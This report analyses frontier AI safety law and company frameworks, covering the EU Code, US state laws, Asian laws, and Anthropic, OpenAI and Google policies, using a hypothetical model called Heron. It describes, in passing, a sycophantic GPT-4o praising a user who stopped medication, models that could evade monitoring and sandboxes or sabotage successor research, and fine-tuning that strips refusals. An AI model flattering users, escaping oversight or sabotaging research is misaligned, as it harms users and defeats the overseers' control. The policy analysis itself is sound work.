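Under the Code, as Samwald and colleagues set it out, a company must update its Model Report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". The examples include:

- a condition has arisen that the company itself had named as one that would defeat its justification;
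- the model's abilities, tendencies or tools have changed materially, for instance through more training or more inference compute;
- people are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one;
- better tests or new evidence suggest that the earlier assessment was materially wrong.

A company may therefore have to reassess a model that it hasn't changed. If a rival's model with similar abilities escaped its test environment, Heron's maker would have to reconsider whether its own safety argument still held.

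The list doesn't include new system prompts or weaker filters. The company must include the system prompt in its Model Report, but changing the prompt or weakening a filter requires an update only if it undermines the justification. If the company had called Heron's knowledge of nerve agents acceptable because a filter blocked questions about them, loosening that filter would clearly require an update.

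When the company changes a model deliberately and the change triggers an update, it must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before customers get the new version. In other cases it has a "reasonable amount of time" to do this. It can reuse any part of the earlier assessment that is still appropriate. The company must send the AI Office the updated report, with a log of what changed and why, within five business days of approving it.

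The six-month rule applies to a company's most capable models even when nothing else has triggered an update. Each update is based on a full risk assessment, which normally includes independent external evaluators, so the Code in effect requires outside testing twice a year. A company can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed.

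One could object that a fixed schedule makes safety staff write reports about models whose risks haven't changed. The first exception largely answers this.

### Monitoring after release

A company can't act on a change it hasn't noticed. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model sycophantic. When a user told ChatGPT they had stopped taking their medication and begun a spiritual awakening, it replied that it was proud of them, according to The Future Society. OpenAI had changed the model deliberately, but presumably didn't intend to make it sycophantic.

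Signatories must monitor a model from its release until they retire it. The Code suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, paying people who find flaws, searching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. Signatories that run their own products on the model must monitor it there too.

The company must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, these versions' written reasoning. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The findings could reveal problems that the company would rather not publicise, although the company chooses the evaluators under criteria that it writes and publishes. The access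 duty doesn't apply to a "similarly safe or safer" model.

If people run downloaded copies of Heron on their own computers, its maker has no logs to analyse and may learn about a dangerous modified copy only from the news.

### What "substantially modified" means in the states

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company decides that a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Kwon and Casper note that New York's law contains the same provision. SB 53 itself doesn't define "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", the wording quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

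This wording applies less clearly to new tools and extra inference compute than the Code's, which names both. If Heron's weights stay the same, its maker could argue that it hasn't modified the model, even if Heron can now do much more. A regulator could answer that customers are getting a different version in every way that affects risk, and the wording doesn't settle which of them is right.

The company's own definition may not settle the question either. The framework has to describe the company's method, but the duty to publish a report uses the ordinary words "substantially modified". If Heron's maker wrote that only a doubling of training compute counts, the state could argue that the company had followed its framework and still broken the law. A smaller developer, which must publish the report but not a framework, may have no published definition.

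### Ten small updates

Suppose Heron completes 30 percent of the tasks in its maker's hacking test at release. The company's framework treats a version as substantially modified if it scores more than five percentage points higher than the previous version. The company releases an update every three weeks, and each one adds three percentage points. After ten updates, in week 30, Heron completes 60 percent of the tasks, although no single update exceeded the five-point threshold.

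| Rule | When it first applies | Heron's score at that point |
|---|---|---|
| State report, comparing each version with the one before | Never | 60 percent after the tenth update |
| State report, comparing each version with the last one reported | Update 2, in week 6 | 36 percent |
| EU update, if the Model Report said its justification would fail once Heron completed half the tasks | Before update 7, in week 21 | 51 percent |
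| EU six-month update, if nothing triggers an earlier one | Around week 26, after update 8 | 54 percent |

The first two rows differ only in which earlier version the company uses for comparison. State law doesn't specify which version to use, so Heron's hacking ability can double without the company's own definition ever requiring a new transparency report. If the company compared each version with the last one it had reported on, it would publish five reports over the ten updates, which seems a tolerable burden because the reports mainly summarise assessments.

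Kwon and Casper describe a company that dismisses each small change to an internal system and never adds the changes up. The same problem can arise for released models under the EU rules, but the company has less excuse under the Code's wording. The test is whether the justification in the Model Report still holds. Heron's maker wrote that justification for a model that completed 30 percent of the tasks, so comparing update 6 only with update 5 would not show whether it still holds.

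A company could also overlook the gain honestly. If the hacking test has 200 tasks, the standard error of a 30 percent score, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is:

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points

One update adds only three points, so a team that compared each version with the one before it might reasonably conclude that nothing had changed. But the total gain of 30 points is far too large to be chance.

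The Code also makes it harder for a company to avoid outside evaluation through a series of small updates. A company can call a version "similarly safe or safer" only by comparing it with a reference model, and the new version's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible or minor differences. Unless the reference model predates the Code, it must have gone through a full assessment, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. Heron's maker therefore couldn't use update 3 as the reference model for update 4 if it had never fully assessed update 3.

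### When someone else changes the model

Further training by Heron's own maker never creates a new model in the European Commission's view. The rule that a large modification can do so applies only to other firms, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out. A firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Heron, the line is:

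(1.07 × 10^26) / 3 ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 operations

That is half the compute used to pretrain Heron, or about $40 million at $2 per chip-hour. Few firms would spend that much to adapt another company's model. The Commission's General FAQ says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, though the guidelines say that more are expected to do so as firms use more compute.

The line is much lower if the modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it. For a model with systemic risk, it falls to a third of the EU threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Suppose a firm uses 5 × 10^24 operations, costing less than $6 million, to adapt Heron to chemistry. That is less than 5 percent of Heron's total compute, so if the firm knows the total, it is well below the line. If Heron's maker keeps the total secret and the firm can't estimate it, the firm is above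 the line and has to notify the Commission and assess and reduce systemic risks.

For models without systemic risk, the fallback is a third of 10^23 operations. A modifier that becomes a provider has documentation and copyright duties only for its own changes and the data it used for them. If a customer fine-tunes Heron through its maker's servers, the company that controls the weights may count as the modifier.

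Compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is. Fine-tuning Heron on ten million tokens of examples in which it obeys harmful requests would take about 2.4 × 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of the one-third threshold, and might remove many of its refusals. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't foresee how a very large modification will change the risk, which implies that the provider should plan for smaller ones. Such planning is sensible before release, since the Code already requires safeguards that withstand fine-tuning, but it helps less once another firm is distributing the altered weights. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat that firm as a provider if it had significantly changed the systemic risk.

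### Four models in seven weeks

Google's releases in late 2026 are a hard test for rules that set the time between assessments in months. According to *奇袭GPT-6.2！谷歌迄今最强Gemini登场，7周内第四发，RSI时代真来了* (杨, 2026), Gemini 4 Neon was the company's fourth Gemini 4 model in seven weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| October 13 | Google describes its safety work on Gemini 4 Argon |
| October 28 | Selected cybersecurity defenders get Gemini 4 Carbon |
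| November 10 | Carbon becomes generally available |
| November 18 | Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon |

The first releases of Carbon and Neon were only 15 working days apart, fewer than the 20 that the Code suggests for most evaluations. A company releasing models this quickly can still meet the Code if it gives evaluators the next model before releasing the current one. But evaluators would then be testing several unfinished models at once, with little time to apply what they learned from one to the next.

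The six-month rule would rarely apply to a company that releases a stronger model every few weeks. The company can often use the exception for a more capable model due within a month, and its older models soon stop being among its most capable. Most of its assessment then happens before each release.

The AI Office may also receive the full report on a model after a newer one is already out. If it believes a company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim Model Report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. If Carbon first reached the EU market on November 10, its full report could have arrived as late as December 1, almost two weeks after Neon's release.

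It is unclear whether Neon is legally a new model. 日本時事新聞's *グーグル、AI「Gemini 4 Neon」発表* (2026) reports that Google built it by reworking Carbon. If that meant training Carbon further, the Commission's guidelines would treat Neon as a version of Carbon, whatever Google called it. A new model needs its own assessment and Model Report before release, whereas a new version needs an updated report only if it undermines the justification in the old one. This distinction could also determine whether California's law requires a transparency report for Neon.

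The same question arises when a single model is released in stages. Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, reports that Google planned to gather feedback from the defenders and revise Carbon's guardrails before a wider release. The public version may have differed from the one the defenders used. Stronger guardrails are unlikely to undermine a safety justification, but releasing a model with advanced cyber abilities to everyone might.

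Companies document small updates in much less detail than flagship models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has more than 90 pages and covers outside testing, safeguards, monitoring after launch and the risk of losing control. For smaller updates, the Future Society had to rely on the companies' changelogs, and it recommends standard public documentation for every change. The Code requires a changelog in each updated Model Report, but the public may never see it.

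The Future Society also proposes matching the assessment to the update. New capabilities, features or platforms would trigger a comprehensive assessment, while minor performance improvements would need a simpler one or none. But its example of a new platform is an iPhone app, and if every update it classed as potentially increasing risk needed a comprehensive assessment, each of the five companies would have had to complete about one a month. Heron's ten updates would also avoid a comprehensive assessment as minor improvements, unless the company had to add up the gains since its last one.

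## What do the companies' own safety frameworks promise at each stage?

The leading AI companies promise the most about the release stage. Their safety frameworks also set some conditions for training and internal use, usually for models that have reached a dangerous level of ability, but contain almost nothing on choosing training data. Some of these promises have legal force, because a state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. But Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a voluntary framework separate from the one they wrote to comply with the law, and OpenAI's most specific promises are in the voluntary one.

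### Voluntary frameworks and legal ones

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8. Anthropic wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53. When it published that framework, Anthropic said the *Responsible Scaling Policy* would stay voluntary and could go beyond the law or differ from it.

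OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the one it keeps under the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) says its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is still the basis for how it handles the most serious risks, including practices that go further than the law requires. In August the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

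OpenAI's two documents set different thresholds for a disaster. The voluntary one covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal one uses California's much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The legal document therefore covers more kinds of accident, but it is much vaguer about what the company will do to prevent them.

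### From a test result to a safeguard

Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises to add safeguards or stop. To set one, the company works out how a model could cause severe harm, decides what abilities it would need to do so, and chooses tests for them.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for hacking. A model reaches "High" if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful vulnerabilities automatically. It reaches "Critical" if, without human guidance, it can either build working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal.

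If Heron's maker used OpenAI's framework, its staff would run automated tests before release. They would already have chosen a score that suggests Heron may have crossed a threshold. Say that score is 60 percent and Heron gets 65. The results would go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, which could accept that Heron has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as weeks of probing by human experts.

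If the group decides that Heron is High, the framework requires tighter security and, before external release, protections against misuse. For large-scale internal use, it requires safeguards in case the model is misaligned (pursues goals its developers didn't intend). Staff then write a report that lists each way Heron could cause severe harm, the safeguard against it, and the evidence that the safeguard works. The group judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which makes the decision. A board committee oversees these decisions, but they don't need approval from anyone outside the company.

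If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI came close to applying this in August. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after testing the then-unreleased model Astra, the company could not rule out Critical ability. OpenAI restricted Astra's network and tool access and paused any internal work with the model that didn't yet meet the stricter controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also put its largest planned run on hold and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

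Some training and evaluation of Astra continued under the new controls, so OpenAI did not halt development completely. OpenAI can argue that it had specified the necessary safeguards and had found only that Astra might be Critical. But the framework also requires extra safeguards for a model that the company forecasts will become Critical, and OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It announced the rewrite eleven days after the Astra finding. The threshold slowed OpenAI's development and considerably hindered its research, but OpenAI itself decided how much slowing down was enough.

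### Which promises are common?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published frameworks of twelve companies. All twelve promise safeguards at deployment, some form of accountability, and updates to the framework. Promises about earlier stages are less common.

| Promise | Companies, out of 12 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
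| Protect model weights | 11 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Set out when to run evaluations | 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Try to draw out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Halt development under some conditions | 8 | Yes, but since narrowed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Address automated AI research as a risk | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Halt release under some conditions | 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

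None of the nine elements METR compares concerns the choice of training data, although experiments suggest that filtering this data can keep some dangerous knowledge out of a model. Only half the companies address automated AI research, the risk most closely tied to internal deployment.

Anthropic has changed its position on halting since that December 2025 comparison. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. In February 2026, it replaced this commitment with promises that depend on competitors. Anthropic will now delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay one if it has strong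 evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker.

Anthropic might rarely be in either position. Neither promise would apply if it had one close rival with poor safeguards, because it would have no clear lead and not all its rivals would be safe. In other cases, the company "would strongly consider" pausing, and the policy allows it to hold a model back voluntarily.

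### How firm is the wording?

The next table lists what Anthropic's voluntary policy and OpenAI's two frameworks promise at each stage, with the relevant section in brackets.

| Stage | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Data selection | Plans to have AI check its development logs for training data that conflicts with its published constitution for Claude (1) | Protects training data from theft but sets no rule for choosing it (Governance, 3) |
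| Evaluation during training | "Will" publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with no tests tied to training progress (3.1) | Risk assessment "may" take place during development (Governance, 2.2) |
| Halting training | "Will" delay in the two competitive situations (Appendix A) | Halt at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards (Preparedness, 2.2) |
| Internal deployment | "Will" publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly more risk than those already analysed (3.1) | Require safeguards against misalignment for large-scale use of a model with High hacking ability (Preparedness, 2.2) |
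| Release | "Will" publish a risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model (3.1) | Doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable (Governance, 2.5) |
| Updates | "Will" publish a new analysis if the updated model is significantly more capable (3.1) | "Will" decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and "may" run lighter tests (Governance, 4) |

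OpenAI's legal framework uses "may" for risk assessment during development, for lighter tests after a change, and for advice from outside experts. This wording doesn't commit OpenAI to any of them, whereas "will" would create a commitment that an outsider could check, at least in principle. Yet the Code of Practice requires signatories to run lighter tests at trigger points. The full framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office might contain firmer commitments than the public summary, but California fines a company for breaking the framework it publishes.

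Anthropic aims to have independent outsiders review its Risk Reports, which set out the dangers of its current models and its reasons for continuing. "Aims to" is only slightly stronger than "may". The company commits to a review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge the conclusions, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in governing the company, asks for one. A lightly redacted report on a very dangerous model might therefore get no outside review.

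Even when a company writes that it "will" do something, it may not be making a firm commitment. Anthropic writes in its policy that, at the point when AI can automate research, it will achieve an "eyes on everything" state, with AI searching complete records of model development for signs of trouble. But this statement is part of an overview of plans set out elsewhere, including in a roadmap whose goals Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments".

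The other three companies' promises vary as much. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Version 3.1, published in April, adds earlier warning levels that trigger some assessment and mitigation before a model reaches the main levels. It also raises the security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' policies, reports that an internal body must approve a written safety case before wide release.

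In the version of its framework that METR quotes, Meta says it "will stop development" if a model reaches the critical threshold and the company can't reduce the risk. xAI's framework sets out numerical thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". Numbers make a promise easier to check, but xAI could ignore these thresholds and procedures and still argue that it had kept its word.

### When does AI start to automate AI research?

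A threshold for automated AI research could apply long before a model's release, since a company with a model capable of such research has strong reason to use it internally first. Anthropic and OpenAI define this threshold very differently.

Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The threshold also applies if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, in a way that seems likely to cause further acceleration. The company measures progress by multiplying growth in compute by gains in efficiency. If each triples in a year, the total gain is ninefold. At twice that speed, one year would bring two years' progress, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

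The July revision clarifies that AI could double the speed of Anthropic's research without the company crossing the threshold, if overall progress were no faster than before. Suppose the fastest pace Anthropic had sustained without much help from AI was a ninefold gain a year, but a chip shortage then cut the pace without AI to threefold. If AI restored the ninefold pace, it would be doubling the speed of research, because two years of threefold gains (3 × 3 = 9) would now take one year. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should detect a runaway acceleration, and in this case the trend could stay level.

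That makes sense for predicting how soon much stronger models will arrive, but less so for deciding how closely to watch the models doing the research, because a model would have the same opportunity to sabotage its successor at either speed. Anthropic partly covers this with a separate threshold for models that have wide access to sensitive systems and enough skill at deception to do lasting damage. It plans to describe these models' behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports.

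A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The Critical threshold is a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. If OpenAI took three months to confirm that speed, it would have produced about three new generations of model by then. Anthropic's test can apply sooner because the company can also act on acceleration it expects.

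If AI tripled the speed of a company's research, the company could cross Anthropic's threshold without meeting OpenAI's speed test for Critical. Under OpenAI's framework, it might then have to meet only the requirement for High, which is tighter security. Models that reach the High threshold for hacking also need safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, but models that reach the High threshold for self-improvement don't. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from when this version came out, objects that hacking is the only category with such a requirement. It also argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because it doesn't specify how sure the company must be that a safeguard works. The omission for self-improvement is hard to justify, since a model that does much of a company's research is well placed to tamper with that research.

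Google DeepMind has moved towards covering this stage. In 2025 it announced a version of its framework that explains in more detail how it assesses risk (Google DeepMind, 2025). In a passage quoted by AI for Less Suffering, the company added that large-scale internal deployments can pose risks once models reach its thresholds for machine learning research, and that it was extending its approach to cover such deployments.

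Anthropic's main promise about internal models is to publish a risk analysis, and the deadline depends on when the company reaches a conclusion about the risk. If staff let Heron do fully autonomous research from June 1 and the company decided on June 20 that this posed significantly more risk than earlier models, the analysis would be due on July 20, seven weeks after the work began. The promise would not prevent Heron from starting the work, but the public could read the analysis, unlike the quarterly summaries that California receives in confidence.

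### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

Under California's law, a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and METR reports similar penalties in the other two states. The wording of a company's framework therefore partly determines what is illegal for that company.

The first public dispute of this kind came in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated High for hacking. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and argued that the safeguards were needed only if a model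 also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

The Preparedness Framework partly supports both sides. Its list of safeguards for High hacking ability includes protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. OpenAI's condition about autonomy comes from the description of the risk beside that list, which says that hacking skill "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy could let a model get around the company's monitoring and sandboxes. Elsewhere, the framework lists a report on misalignment as a possible response to autonomy.

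The Midas Project's reading fits the wording of the requirement better, because a drafter who wanted to add a condition would normally put it in the requirement. OpenAI's reading does fit the purpose of the safeguard, since a model that can't work alone for long is less able to escape its controls. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, wasn't persuaded by OpenAI's reading and said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

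Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to judge whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. It acknowledged having no definitive way to measure this, and relied on indirect tests and its own experts' opinion. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. A regulator would also have needed to know how widely OpenAI's staff were using the new model, because the disputed safeguard concerns large-scale internal use and a public release alone wouldn't trigger it.

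The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large". A company of that size would probably worry more about the publicity than the fine, unless the state counted many violations.

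A similar complaint would be harder to bring now. More than three months after the dispute, OpenAI published its Governance Framework and named it as its framework under SB 53. The new document has a middle tier for hacking that closely resembles High, but OpenAI promises only "appropriate" safeguards and doesn't attach particular ones to any tier. The document covers internal use only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around oversight. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including that risk, so OpenAI's description looks narrower than the topic the law sets.

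The state could still argue that the voluntary Preparedness Framework counts, because OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices. The state could also rely on the ban on misleading statements if OpenAI claimed to follow that framework and didn't. Both arguments are less direct than showing that OpenAI broke a promise in the legal document.

### What Illinois's auditors will check

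From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year. As METR explains, the auditor must know enough about the safety of frontier models, have no financial interest in the developer, and receive pay that doesn't depend on the findings. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and can limit copies.

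The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's framework requirements, explains any material departures, recommends corrections, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, who can ask for access to the full version.

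Heron's maker might promise that it "will" test for sabotage before more than 100 staff get access, that it "may" repeat the test after major updates, and that it "aims to" have an outside expert check the results. The auditor could compare the date of the test with the access records and ask what the company did to find an expert. It couldn't fault the company for not repeating the test, because the company said only that it "may" do so. These checks concern procedure, so if the company promised only to run the first test, the auditor could find that it had complied in full even if Heron failed badly.

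An audit could still have helped with GPT-5.3-Codex. The auditor would have had to decide what OpenAI's framework required, look at how staff were using the model, and explain any material departure in a partly public report. The Midas Project could not do as much from outside, although the auditor's report might have come a year late.

Anthropic has voluntarily committed to a review similar to the Illinois audit. About once a year, it will commission a third party to check whether it has kept the main procedural promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Like the audit, the review won't assess whether the results were safe.

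### Should companies write their own rules?

Supporters of this approach can argue that detailed rules go out of date quickly. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, set a three-month testing schedule and called for testers to spend 1 percent of compute on drawing out a model's abilities. The company dropped both thirteen months later. It had found that the schedule led staff to run frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones. If a legislature had copied those rules into law, changing them might have taken longer.

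Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because the law formalised what the company and many other developers already did, and made them accountable for it. Anthropic also argued that a legal duty stops companies from quietly abandoning their promises as competition grows. A developer can still weaken a promise under the law, but it must publish any material change to its framework and give a reason.

Companies can also act faster and in more detail than legislators. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a monitoring system that examines its models' internal activity and starts automated investigators when something looks wrong. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. No frontier law contains anything this specific. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses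 about 20 percent as much compute as the activity it monitors.

But OpenAI announced these measures in a blog post. They go well beyond its legal framework, so it could probably relax them without breaking SB 53, as long as it didn't mislead anyone about the change. Its internal arrangements can change just as easily. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* notes that OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for the Preparedness Framework in July, a month before announcing the rewrite.

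Competition is a more serious problem. Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause because, if it stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". OpenAI's voluntary framework also allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, though it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Both positions are understandable, but they are good evidence that companies can't be expected to keep promises that put them at a disadvantage to their rivals. A law could fix this by binding all of them at once.

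Anthropic largely agrees. In its policy, it concludes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. In June 2026 the company went further and called for governments to have the power to block dangerous deployments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, adds that transparency is too slow in an emergency. If officials learn from a company's disclosures that a catastrophe is close, SB 53 gives them no special power to respond.

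The present laws also discourage precise promises, because a vague promise is harder to break. A law could reduce this problem by setting a few minimum duties, such as testing for sabotage before extensive internal use, and letting each company choose its method. Companies would still have some reason to be vague about everything above the minimum, but they could no longer avoid the test by leaving it out of their frameworks.

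## Do other national laws, technical standards or government pledges fill the gaps?

Other national laws, technical standards and government pledges fill only a few of the gaps. South Korea requires developers of very large models to manage risk throughout development, but a company that ignores an order to comply faces a fine of only about $20,000. China reviews public AI services before launch but exempts models that a company uses only internally. Japan's law has no penalties. The main technical standards cover almost every stage, including the choice of training data, but let each company decide how much risk to accept. In September 2026, six companies promised at the White House to work with outside auditors, but no law requires them to keep that promise.

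### China's review before launch

China's Interim Measures contain the country's main rules on training data, but Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The Measures would therefore apply if Heron's maker opened a chatbot to people in Shanghai, but not if only its own engineers there used Heron, however capable the model was.

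A company that launches a public service must also follow rules on how it trained the model. Article 8 covers labelling, in which people write or score example answers for training. The company must write clear labelling rules, train the labellers and check samples of their work. These duties are modest, but they concern training methods, which the EU Code and the American state laws hardly regulate. These checks probably wouldn't have caught the faulty rewards in OpenAI's training, because the problem was in the tasks and graders.

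Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general chatbots. The company files through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China and normally can't launch until the regulator accepts the filing. The regulator reported that 302 services had completed this process by the end of 2024. China therefore reaches the "outside check" level at release, and is stricter at this stage than Europe or the United States, where the law doesn't require official approval for a release.

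But the review mostly covers content. The 2024 technical document that set the sampling rules for training data also has rules for testing a model's answers. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank covering 31 kinds of risk, such as subversion, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it shouldn't answer. Neither test would show whether Heron could break into a computer network by itself.

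Under the same document, providers should watch for AI that can deceive people, copy or modify itself, or help with malware or biological or chemical weapons. A company could pass the numerical tests without measuring any of these dangers, because the document sets no test for them.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on January 1, 2026. Its article on AI commits the state to supporting research and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it doesn't require developers to test or report anything.

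### South Korea's duties for very large models

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, covers more of a frontier model's development. Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with more compute than a threshold the government sets by decree, currently 10^26 operations. Other criteria in the decree are whether the system uses the most advanced technology and whether it could have serious, widespread effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. The company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's lifecycle, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

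On paper, this reaches the "act" and "report" levels at every stage, but the duty may begin late. Article 32 refers to compute used for training, and Heron doesn't reach 10^26 operations until about four-fifths of the way through reinforcement learning. Unlike California's law, the article doesn't mention developers that have only begun a training run or intend to use that much compute. Heron's maker could therefore argue that it had no duty under the article during data selection and pretraining. The ministry could still ask the company to review those stages afterward, for example to check whether the training data contained pathogen protocols, but by then the company couldn't easily remove what Heron had learned.

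It's less clear whether the Act covers internal deployment. The Act defines an AI developer as a business that develops AI and provides it, so a company that never supplies a model to anyone may not be covered. Heron's maker would qualify once it sold Heron in Korea, and the ministry could then argue that Article 32 also covers the company's unreleased research model. But the Act covers conduct abroad only if it affects the Korean market or Korean users. A model that only staff in San Francisco use might not have that effect, at least until it helps to build a product sold in Korea.

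If the ministry suspects a breach, it can investigate and order the company to correct the problem or stop the activity. The maximum fine for ignoring such an order is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is 0.004 percent of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million. The government has said it will wait at least a year before imposing fines. A large developer would have more reason to worry about the order, and about its reputation with Korean customers, than about the fine.

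### Japan's law without penalties

Japan chose to promote AI instead of regulating it closely. Its 2025 act on AI research, development and use took full effect on September 1 of that year. Article 7 directs businesses that develop or provide AI products to cooperate with government measures, and Article 13 directs the government to write guidelines consistent with international norms. Under Article 16, officials can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance or advice.

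The act mentions research and development as well as use, so officials could in principle look into pretraining or an internal model. It also lists transparency in development among its basic principles. But it doesn't require a developer to test a model, protect its weights or file a report, and it sets no fines. It rates "none" on the five-level scale for every stage, although a Japanese company might find it awkward to refuse an official's request.

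| | China | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes the main duties apply | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | Training compute above 10^26 operations, with further criteria | Developing, providing or using AI in business |
| Earliest stage with a specific duty | Data selection, if the company offers a public service | Disputed; at the latest, once the model passes the threshold | None |
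| Internal deployment | Exempt | Unclear | No specific duty |
| Who sees the result | Cyberspace Administration of China | Ministry of Science and ICT | No regular filing |
| If the company refuses | Officials can suspend the service | Order to correct or stop, then a fine of up to 30 million won | No penalty |

### What the standards ask for

The best-known American standard is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For Heron, the company would assign responsibility for safety, work out how the model could cause harm, test for those harms, and decide what to do about them. One step is to decide whether development or deployment "should proceed", so the framework covers decisions made well before release.

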